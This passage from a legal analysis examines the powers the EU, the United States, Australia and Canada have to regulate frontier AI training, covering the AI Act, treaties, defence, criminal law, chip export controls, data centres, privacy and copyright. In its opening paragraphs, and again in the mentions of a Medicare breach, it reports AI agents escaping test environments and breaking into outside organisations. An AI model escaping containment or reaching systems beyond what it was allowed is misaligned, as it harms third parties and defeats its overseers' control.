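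The first serious dispute is about testing. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers responded that the research exclusion puts such testing beyond the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

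Under Article 2(8), the Act still applies to "testing in real world conditions", but it uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and these companies had not planned for their models to break into other organisations. The Commission's better argument would be that the model was on its way to the EU market, so that Article 55 covered the risks of developing it. If the developer had never intended to release the model, the Commission would have to rely on the uncertain arguments about internal use.

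The Commission seems to think that the duty to report incidents applies during testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the publicly reported steps had not gone beyond requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaign groups were by then urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

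### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left these disputes unresolved. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. It did not change the market trigger, the research exclusions, the compute threshold or the duties of model providers.

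One amendment could help the Commission examine in-house AI. With some exceptions, it gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Office's officials can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs them. If Pistillo is right about own use, they could inspect a system that only the developer's employees use. These powers don't apply to a model that the developer has not yet built into a system.

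The omnibus also removed a provision of the original Act that let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. The promise in the Code of Practice to stop development if the risks become unacceptable therefore still applies only to companies that sign the Code.

### Staying off the EU market

A developer can avoid the model duties by keeping its model out of the EU. A Californian company could train a model in California, sell access only to Americans and keep its European staff from using the model or its output. It would then have no duties to the Commission under the Act, however dangerous the model was.

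If the company clearly excluded the EU and another firm still built the model into a product for Europeans, the Commission's guidelines would treat the second firm as the model's provider, making it answerable for a model whose training it had not controlled. Most large commercial developers will not want to give up European customers permanently, but they can train a model and use it elsewhere for months before deciding whether to release it in Europe.

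The seller is the only one of the four developers that the Act clearly covers. The Act probably applies to the internal user from when its staff in the EU first use the model, if the courts accept the argument from recital 97. On Pistillo's reading, the Act doesn't cover the internal user's training before that point. On the Commission's reading, it doesn't clearly cover that training either, because the developer plans no release.

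The university can rely on the exclusion for scientific research as long as it develops and uses its model only for that purpose. The AI Act would not require it even to give notice of the training run, although EU law would require it to get permission for an experiment on a mouse. If it later let companies use the model, it would probably lose the exclusion.

The volunteers' position depends on whether giving away the weights is a commercial activity. Under the Commission's general guide to product law, which Pistillo cites, a non-profit organisation can engage in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies a product and its intentions. A group that publishes one model and has no business connected with it has a good argument that it has not placed the model on the market. If that argument fails, the open licence won't exempt the group from the duties on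 systemic risk, and the Commission will have to work out which of the volunteers is the provider.

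## Powers that do not depend on trade: treaties, defence and criminal law

The volunteers and the university are hard to regulate under the AI Act because its rules for models depend on the model being supplied commercially. By contrast, a ban on making nerve gas applies to a company, a professor or a religious sect, whether or not they mean to sell it. Such bans often implement a treaty. Governments could try to regulate training in a similar way, based on an international obligation or on the danger the training poses.

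### Birds that cross a border

In the United States, a treaty can give Congress power over a subject that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states. In 1913 Congress passed an act to protect migratory birds, but two federal trial courts held it unconstitutional. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain, which acted for Canada. Both countries agreed to closed hunting seasons and promised to propose laws to enforce them. Congress passed a new act in 1918, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden named Holland from enforcing it.

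In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the US Supreme Court upheld the Migratory Bird Treaty Act by seven votes to two. The Constitution expressly gives the president and the Senate the power to make treaties, and Congress may pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out any federal power. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, so was the statute, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty. He stressed that the birds were only passing through Missouri and that the country could protect them only by acting with another country. Both points apply to model weights, which can quickly leave a state.

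Under *Holland*, a treaty that required governments to license large training runs would let Congress bind all four developers without showing any effect on commerce. This would matter most if the Supreme Court overruled *Raich*. The route is slow, however, because two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty and both houses must then pass a statute to carry it out. The Senate is also extremely careful not to accept obligations that intrude on the states' traditional authority, according to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*.

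*Holland* is also less secure than it was. Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, under the statute that implements the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. After learning that her husband had fathered her closest friend's child, Bond had made at least 24 visits to spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend's only injury was a burned thumb, which she rinsed with water.

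In 2014, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed in *Bond v. United States* that the charge against Bond had to fail. Six read the statute as not covering her, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to punish purely local crimes, so they did not need to reconsider *Holland*. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that the other three would have held that the treaty power could not support the prosecution.

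Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, wanted to abandon Holmes's rule. He argued that a power to *make* treaties lets Congress pay for negotiators, or for spies to watch the other side, but not carry out the treaty. Under *Holland*, he wrote, Congress was "only one treaty away from acquiring a general police power", and could even use a treaty to revive the gun law that the Court had struck down in *Lopez*. His textual argument is serious, but it would let the president and Senate make promises to other countries that Congress had no power to keep. Justice Samuel Alito argued more narrowly that treaties may deal only with matters of legitimate international concern. A treaty on frontier training would probably pass his test, because stolen weights and cyberattacks easily cross borders.

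Congress could easily meet the majority's demand for clear words. On the government's reading, the chemical weapons statute was so broad that it covered a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with vinegar. A ban on starting a training run above 10²⁶ operations without a licence would cover very few people, and they would know that it applied to them. Congress could also cite other powers in the same act, such as its power over interstate commerce. The prosecutors in Bond had given up the argument based on that power, but future prosecutors would not have to.

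### Australia: a treaty on any subject

Australia's parliament has a similar power, and there is less doubt about it. Section 51(xxix) of the constitution lets Parliament make laws about "external affairs". The *Tasmanian Dam Case* upheld a ban on the dam partly because the ban carried out the World Heritage Convention. Since then, as Hull explains, Parliament has been able to implement a treaty on any subject. The government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament, so it would not face an obstacle like the American two-thirds rule.

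The statute does have to fit the treaty. In *The King against Burgess; Ex parte Henry* (1936), a pilot challenged his conviction for flying without a licence. The High Court of Australia accepted that Parliament could carry out a 1919 convention on air navigation, but the pilot won because the regulations departed too far from it. Chief Justice Garfield Barwick later said that Parliament chooses the means and the court decides whether they are "appropriate and adapted" to implementing the treaty, as quoted in a report on treaties by a committee of the Parliament of Australia.

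In the *Industrial Relations Act Case* (1996), the High Court applied this test to a statute in which Parliament had relied on international labour conventions to set national rules on minimum wages, equal pay and dismissal. The Court upheld most of the rules. It held that a treaty must be specific enough to direct the general course governments should take, and that Parliament may carry out only part of a treaty if that part still counts as implementing it. But it struck down a rule against "harsh, unjust or unreasonable" dismissals, because the convention required only a valid reason and a fair procedure.

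A treaty that only promised safe and trustworthy AI would therefore be too vague to support a law requiring a licence to train models. If a treaty required governments to license training runs above 10²⁶ operations, Parliament could require the licence, send inspectors and punish offenders. Parliament would have trouble using the same treaty to license runs a thousand times smaller, unless it could show that exempting them would defeat the treaty's purpose.

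Australia's external affairs power also covers conduct abroad, even without a treaty. In *XYZ v Commonwealth* (2006), the High Court upheld a law against Australians who sexually abuse children in other countries. Parliament could in the same way forbid Australians to join an unlicensed training run overseas. The Court has not settled whether Parliament can regulate conduct inside Australia solely because the subject is of international concern, when no treaty requires the law. No majority of the Court has decided whether a law stays valid after the treaty behind it ends, which would matter if other governments abandoned an AI treaty.

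### Bans on developing weapons

Two existing treaties show that such a law can apply to development. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention both forbid governments to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, and require governments to stop people on their territory from doing so. The American chemical weapons statute therefore makes it illegal to knowingly "develop, produce, otherwise acquire" or possess a chemical weapon. A separate American act on biological weapons sets a maximum sentence of life in prison. Australia's Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994 also makes development a crime.

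These laws apply to individuals, so each member of a group who knowingly takes part commits an offence, even if the group has not formed a company. Prosecutors can act before any sale or injury, although the American government could cite only a handful of cases under the chemical weapons statute when *Bond* reached the Supreme Court.

These laws are hard to copy for AI because they depend mainly on purpose. A toxic chemical is not a chemical weapon if its owner has it for industry, research, medicine or another peaceful purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The volunteers, the university, OpenAI and Anthropic all train their models for peaceful reasons. A developer who deliberately trained a model to help a terrorist group make sarin could be guilty of assisting the group, because the American statute covers assistance "in any way". But nobody could use that statute against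 the developer of a general-purpose model just because the model turned out to be dangerously good at chemistry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has stricter rules for the few chemicals on its first schedule, such as sarin and ricin, which have little peaceful use. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine without declaring the work. It needs its government's approval to make more, and most such facilities may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. Each country may hold no more than a tonne in total. An AI treaty could copy this structure, with a compute threshold instead of a weight. But compute indicates danger less reliably than the weight of sarin does, because a well-designed small training run can produce a better model than a wasteful large one.

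A government might also argue that it can rely on an existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. The Convention requires it to take any necessary measures to prevent the development of biological weapons, and a frontier model could help someone develop one. In Australia, this would probably support a duty to test models for dangerous biological knowledge before training finishes, and perhaps a duty to remove certain papers from the training data. It would be much weaker support for a ban on all large training runs. In the *Tasmanian Dam Case*, Justice William Deane gave the example of a treaty against an obscure sheep disease that had not reached Australia, and said Parliament could not rely on it to order the slaughter of every sheep in the country.

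### What the first AI treaty leaves out

The treaty that comes nearest to covering training is a convention on AI and human rights, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature. The Council is a body of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The convention covers activities throughout the "lifecycle" of AI systems, and its official explanatory report lists planning, data collection and model building among them.

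Article 3(3) excludes most training from the convention. It exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or a similar activity could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention also excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to work that protects their national security. Without the research exclusion, the convention would directly cover the university, which is a public body.

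Training can become relevant once a developer makes a system available for use. According to the explanatory report, such systems should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". The AI Act's documentation duties similarly apply from release but cover earlier training. A testing accident such as the Medicare breach might fall within the exception for tests that could interfere with rights, though under the convention each government would still choose its response.

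The convention was not in force in late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By then it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Australia took part in the negotiations but had not signed.

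When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply it through the AI Act to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems. That wording leaves out developers who do none of these things, so even if the convention comes into force, it will give legislators hardly any support for requiring a licence to train models. No AI treaty in force requires governments to control training, so for now the treaty power is useful mainly to a government willing to negotiate one that does.

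### Defence, in war and in peace

A government that can't wait for a treaty may prefer to use Australia's defence power, in section 51(vi). Unlike most of Parliament's powers, it depends on a law's purpose, and the High Court allows more under it when the country faces greater danger. During the First World War, the Court let the government fix the price of bread. In 1943, although Australia was at war with Japan, the Court refused to let the government limit the number of university students because the connection with defence was too weak. Four years after the war ended, it struck down petrol rationing that the government had kept in place.

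The *Communist Party Case* (1951) is the main authority on the defence power short of general war. Parliament had passed an act to dissolve the party, with a long preamble on its alleged plans for sabotage and revolution. Although Australian troops were fighting in Korea, six of the seven judges held the act invalid. It punished a named organisation instead of forbidding dangerous conduct, and it gave the courts no way to check whether the party was a threat. Justice Wilfred Fullagar explained that a power to make laws about lighthouses does not let Parliament make laws about anything it believes to be a lighthouse.

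An act that let a minister stop any training run the minister considered a threat to the country would have the same defect. Parliament could more safely define the dangerous conduct, such as training above a threshold without protecting the weights, and let courts decide whether a developer had done it.

In *Thomas v Mowbray* (2007), the Court accepted that defence includes protection against terrorists as well as foreign armies. Jack Thomas had trained with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, and a magistrate had imposed a curfew and other restrictions on him under a law that did not require proof of a crime. Six of the seven judges agreed that the defence power could support such a law, though one of the six thought the law invalid on other grounds. The judges could take account of well-known attacks, including the Bali bombings of 2002, which killed 88 Australians.

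AI has no comparable record yet. The Medicare breach is evidence that a model can cause trouble while still in training, but breaking into a website of health statistics is far less serious than a bombing. Today the defence power would probably support duties to protect weights from foreign spies, and perhaps the early access for security agencies that the parliamentary committee recommended. It is doubtful that the power would support a general ban on frontier training, but that could change within days of a serious attack. The ban would then apply to anyone, including volunteers in one building in Melbourne.

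### The president and the steel mills

In a statute on frontier training, the United States Congress could cite its powers to raise armies and provide for the common defence, as it cited defence in the Atomic Energy Act. A president acting without a statute would have a much weaker legal basis.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman faced a strike in the steel industry. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills, arguing that soldiers would otherwise run short of weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, holding that his position as commander-in-chief did not let him seize private factories at home and that no statute authorised the seizure.

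Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain and may depend on events. Jackson placed the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and had rejected a general power to seize plants.

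An order to halt every large training run would be much like Truman's, because it would control private production inside the country for the sake of national security. None of the older emergency statutes clearly authorises such an order, but Congress has not refused the power outright. If the FRONTIER Act lapses, developers will point out that Congress considered letting the commerce secretary suspend development but did not, though courts usually give little weight to a bill that never reached a vote. The president would probably have more freedom during an actual attack, such as a model spreading through the computers that run a power grid, because presidents may respond to sudden attacks before Congress meets. That emergency power would not support a permanent licensing system. The president can also refuse to buy from companies that train unsafely, but this would not affect the volunteers.

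### Canada's power over crime

Canada offers a more direct way to ban dangerous training. In the United States and Australia the states make most criminal law, but section 91(27) of Canada's Constitution Act, 1867 gives that power to the federal parliament. A Canadian criminal law needs no connection with trade, but it must have a prohibition, a penalty and a purpose that courts accept as criminal, such as protecting health, safety or morality. Protecting an industry from competition is not enough, so in 1948 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a ban on making margarine that had protected dairy farmers.

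The power can also support fairly complicated regulation. In 1990 federal prosecutors charged Hydro-Québec, a state-owned electricity company, with discharging toxic chemicals called PCBs into a Quebec watercourse, according to CELA's *Hydro Quebec decision loud hurray or last hurrah*. The company had broken an interim order made under a federal act that let ministers decide which substances were toxic and restrict them. All the lower courts ruled for the company, but in *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997) the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the scheme five to four, accepting environmental protection as a criminal law purpose. Three years later the Court unanimously upheld a law requiring every gun owner to get a licence and register each gun.

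Research proved harder to regulate. In 2004 Canada's Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act, which banned some practices, including human cloning and paying a woman to be a surrogate mother. Other work, such as altering human embryos or combining human and animal genes, required a federal licence and licensed premises. Quebec accepted the bans on cloning and commercial surrogacy but challenged most of the rest through a reference, a procedure in which judges advise a government on whether a law is valid.

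The Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges split three ways in *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and three others would have upheld all the disputed sections. They saw the licences as part of the bans, since mixing human and animal genes could raise moral concerns "long before such experiments result in the creation of a new life form". Justices Louis LeBel and Marie Deschamps, with two others, would have struck all the sections down. They wrote that Parliament could suppress a real evil if it had reasonable grounds to expect harm, but that nothing in the record showed this work was reprehensible or seriously dangerous. In their view, Parliament's real aim was to set national standards for a useful health service, which was a provincial matter.

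Justice Thomas Cromwell, who had the deciding vote, upheld the sections on donors' consent, donors' ages and the repayment of expenses. He rejected the licensing sections because they regulated "virtually every aspect of research and clinical practice" in the field. Mitchell, in *Not a General Regulatory Power*, takes the decision as a sign that most of the judges had become uneasy about Parliament using criminal law as a general power to regulate.

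The Court was more generous to Parliament in 2020, when it upheld a law against requiring people to take genetic tests or disclose the results as a condition of a contract or service. The vote was five to four, and even the federal government had argued the law was invalid. Three of the five judges in the majority thought Parliament needed only a reasoned apprehension of harm, without proof that the harm would be serious. The other two relied on the law's protection of health. The four dissenters saw the law as regulating insurance and other contracts, which are provincial matters.

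### A Canadian ban on training

On the Court's decisions so far, Canada's parliament could very probably make it a crime to start a training run above 10²⁶ operations until a regulator had found a safe way to do it. The law would contain a prohibition and a penalty, and its purpose would be to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. The nearest comparison is Canada's bans on cloning, which Quebec never contested.

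A licensing system would be less secure but still defensible. Parliament should present the licence as an exception to a ban on dangerous work, as it did with guns and toxic chemicals. It should also gather evidence of the danger, and the test results that developers already publish would help. A statute that also aimed to promote Canadian research, spread the benefits of AI and set professional standards for laboratories would look more like the rules that failed in 2010. Lawyers for universities would also argue that education is under provincial jurisdiction.

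Canada's Parliament could also rely on its power to make laws for "peace, order and good government", which covers matters of national concern. In the 2021 carbon-pricing reference, the Supreme Court upheld minimum national prices for greenhouse gas emissions, six to three. The federal government had to show that the matter concerned the whole country, that it was specific and different from what provinces normally regulate, and that one province's failure to act would expose others to grave harm. The judges then weighed the effect on provincial powers.

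A narrow rule on frontier training fits this test quite well. If Alberta refused to regulate a data centre, a model trained there could attack a hospital in Nova Scotia. Opponents would reply that Canada hosts little of the world's frontier training, so a Canadian rule would hardly reduce the danger, but the Court rejected a similar argument about Canada's small share of global emissions. Artificial intelligence as a whole would be far too broad a subject, because it would let the federal parliament regulate schools, hospitals and most workplaces.

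Canada can't use a treaty to avoid these questions. In the *Labour Conventions Case* (1937), the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, held that signing a treaty gives the federal parliament no new power over provincial subjects. *Holland* and the *Tasmanian Dam Case* set the opposite rule for the United States and Australia, so a treaty on training would help most in those two countries, whose national legislatures have no general power over crime.

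Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act used these powers cautiously. Introduced in June 2022 as part of a bill, it would have regulated the design and development of AI systems as well as their supply. But its main rules covered only work done "in the course of international or interprovincial trade and commerce", which would have brought back the doubt about volunteers. It also contained general criminal offences, including one for using unlawfully obtained personal information to develop a system and another that applied only after someone had made a harmful system available. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Parliament therefore never used its criminal law power against dangerous training, although it probably could have.

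The EU has a much smaller power over crime. Article 83 TFEU lets it set minimum rules on a short list of serious cross-border offences, including terrorism and computer crime. A 2013 directive under that article requires member states to punish people who produce software designed mainly for hacking, if they intend someone to use it that way. The offence covers development even without a sale, but a general-purpose model would almost never meet its conditions. The Council could add reckless training to the list only by a unanimous vote and with the European Parliament's consent.

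### The volunteers and the university

These powers remove most of the volunteers' legal advantages. Canada's Parliament could already pass a criminal law that applied to them. In Australia, the group training on its own machines in one building would come within federal power if a suitable treaty existed or the threat became grave enough. Congress could probably regulate that group already, and a treaty would preserve its power to do so if the Supreme Court narrowed the commerce clause. The EU would still need a link to its market or a unanimous decision. Finding the volunteers and proving who took part would be harder than establishing the power to punish them.

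The university is in a better position because of how legislators usually write such laws. Weapons treaties allow peaceful research, and the Council of Europe's convention excludes research on unreleased systems. In Canada, a broad law on AI research could also face the same objection that succeeded in 2010. But the university has no general immunity. The limits on sarin and the ban on cloning already apply to its researchers, and a clear ban on training above a high threshold, backed by evidence of danger, could apply to them too.

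## Controls on what training needs: chips, data centres and data

A government that can't regulate training directly, or doesn't want to, can regulate the chips, buildings and data that training needs. Its power over these inputs is often clearer than its power over AI research. The US and Australian constitutions expressly give their national legislatures power over foreign trade and copyright. The EU's treaties cover foreign trade and the protection of personal data. None of these powers depends on a developer selling the finished model.

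Legislators wrote most of the existing rules on chips, data centres and data for reasons other than regulating AI training, such as keeping chips from a foreign army, holding down electricity bills or protecting authors' income. Very few depend on what a model can do.

### Chips that leave the United States

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, mainly to China. The rules grade a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for frontier training from 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800.

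In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places, so the Bureau can find out who will use a cluster in Shanghai, but the list doesn't show what they will train on it.

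Chinese companies could also use chips they weren't allowed to import by renting them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau's old view that remote use is not an export also applied to rented computing power. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

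The rule controls the physical chip and makes the licence depend on who will use the chip. It therefore avoids the weak point of the June letter to Anthropic, which had to treat remote access as an export.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for a frontier run, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The limit would be a serious obstacle to a Chinese company planning a frontier run abroad, though it leaves room for smaller projects. Operators can't avoid it by dividing a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts serving such customers. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres that were serving them before the rule have 90 days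 to get a licence. That gives them until 17 February 2027.

The same rule requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Regardless of Malaysian AI law, a Malaysian developer therefore needs American approval to buy chips that a developer in Texas can buy without it.

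Even a Chinese company may be able to rent chips inside the United States. A chip moved from a Texan warehouse to a Texan data centre hasn't been exported, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as targeting data centres in "third countries". The Remote Access Security Act would cover remote use that could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*), and the Senate referred it to its banking committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*).

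One part of export policy concerns the model itself. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that suppliers may need a licence if they know someone will use their chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* gives the example of chips supplied to a foreign cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies. Like the weapons treaties, the policy depends on purpose, so it leaves out civilian models.

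President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further by imposing export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also presumed that renting certain computing services to Chinese customers would lead to an unauthorised export of such a model (National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*). In effect, it treated the end of a customer's training run as an export. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the control on weights. In March of that year, it had also withdrawn a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

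### Who rents the computers

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips and how long they run, so it could tell a government about a training run before the model exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer whose purchase could let it train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

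The proposal rested on IEEPA, an emergency law that requires a foreign threat, so it left out American customers. It would mainly have given the government information, but the commerce secretary could also have restricted accounts for foreigners with a record of supplying or using cloud services for cyberattacks, or for customers from countries where this was common. Some companies had earlier told the Bureau that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. Others expected customers to move to foreign providers, a reasonable worry because the rule would have applied only to American providers.

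The consultation on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also records the rule as proposed and not enacted. The training reports lost their legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks are based on an order Trump himself issued in the last days of his first term, so a future rule could revive them more easily.

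The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, is much weaker. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), by the news agency IANS, existing law restricts what cloud companies can tell the government about their customers, and the bill would let them report suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would "require" companies to verify their users, but the reporting IANS describes is voluntary.

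The customer checks in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered Americans too, but no federal rule now requires checks on American customers. Such a rule would still miss a company that used its models internally and owned its chips, because no computing provider would be involved to report the company.

### Power, water and land

A frontier data centre needs a site, a grid connection and often a lot of water, so governments have many chances to refuse or delay it before any training begins. Australia's planned standards would require large data centres to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, pay the full cost of their connection and minimise their water use, according to Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*. In return, they would get faster approvals. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) notes that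 the government had not yet settled what counts as a "large data centre" or how enforcement would work.

The Northern Territory government called federal plans to prevent gas-fuelled power stations an "overreach". At a meeting of energy ministers on 28 July 2026, Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed nationally consistent standards and the requirement for data centres to underwrite new renewable power, Corrs reports.

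These objections are stronger politically than legally. The federal parliament can make laws for a territory on any subject, so it could override the Northern Territory. Queensland has more protection because it is a state. But most companies that build large data centres are trading or foreign corporations, so the corporations power would probably support the standards there too. The federal government still has good reason to seek the states' agreement, because they run most of the planning system.

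In the United States, much of the resistance to data centres is local. On 3 November 2026 voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, out of 41 that CNBC counted in 10 states (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water and air pollution among opponents' reasons. In Congress, Senate Democrats blocked a House bill meant to protect households from data centres' energy costs, arguing that it didn't go far enough (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*).

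The EU already requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use. The European Commission's Cloud and AI Development Act, announced in April 2025, is mainly meant to increase computing by at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If the EU wanted to use environmental law to restrict where data centres are built, it would normally need the agreement of every member state's government, because Article 192 TFEU requires this for environmental measures that affect town planning, land use or the quantity of available water.

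All these rules apply equally to data centres that train frontier models and those that store photographs. An operator could satisfy every Australian condition by building enough solar panels and batteries, and then train any model it chose. Refusing to approve a new data centre can delay a training run or move it to another town, but doesn't affect a developer with space in an existing data centre.

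A government could use the same permit to control what the computers do. The Australian parliamentary committee proposed a rule of this kind, which would make early access to new models a condition of training in the country. Parliament would need a power that covers the developer or the training, because the rule would no longer be about electricity or land. If the developer is a company, the corporations power is enough.

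### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the "processing" of information about identifiable people. Processing includes collecting and storing web pages that contain people's names, and using those pages to train a model. The GDPR therefore applies from the first day of data collection, even if the developer later deletes the model. It covers developers based in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

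A developer needs a legal ground for using the data. It can't realistically get consent from everyone whose name appears on the internet, so it usually relies on "legitimate interests". To do so, it must have a lawful interest, the data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024) that AI training can meet this test. Whether it does depends on factors such as whether people could reasonably expect the use and whether they had a chance to object. The Board also said that a model is anonymous only if the risk that someone could extract personal data from it is insignificant. It rejected the idea that models are always anonymous because they consist of numbers.

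Under the opinion, regulators may order a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to delete some or all of the data, or even the model. But if the developer really has made the model anonymous before using it, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect whether the use is lawful. The developer could then keep the model but still be fined for the training.

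Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of European users' posts to train its Grok models. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and the regulator dropped the case when X made that promise permanent. Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' posts in June 2024 at the regulator's request. It went ahead in May 2025, after giving users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it.

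A regulator delayed Meta's use of a large dataset for almost a year, which is more than any AI safety agency has achieved in Europe. But the delay applied to only one source of data, and Meta could train on other text in the meantime. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train AI, which would make similar delays less likely.

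Australia's Privacy Act also covers personal information in training data, according to Legal 500. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC mostly relies on its power over deceptive practices, as in the Everalbum case.

### Copyright

A developer copies books, articles and pictures when it assembles training data, so copyright law also applies long before the model is released. In the United States, the main question is whether the copying is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for it.

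In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books it had bought, but that downloading millions of pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many cases.

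The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 29 September 2026. It held that ROSS Intelligence's use of summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). Whether training generative AI is fair use therefore remains an open question. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

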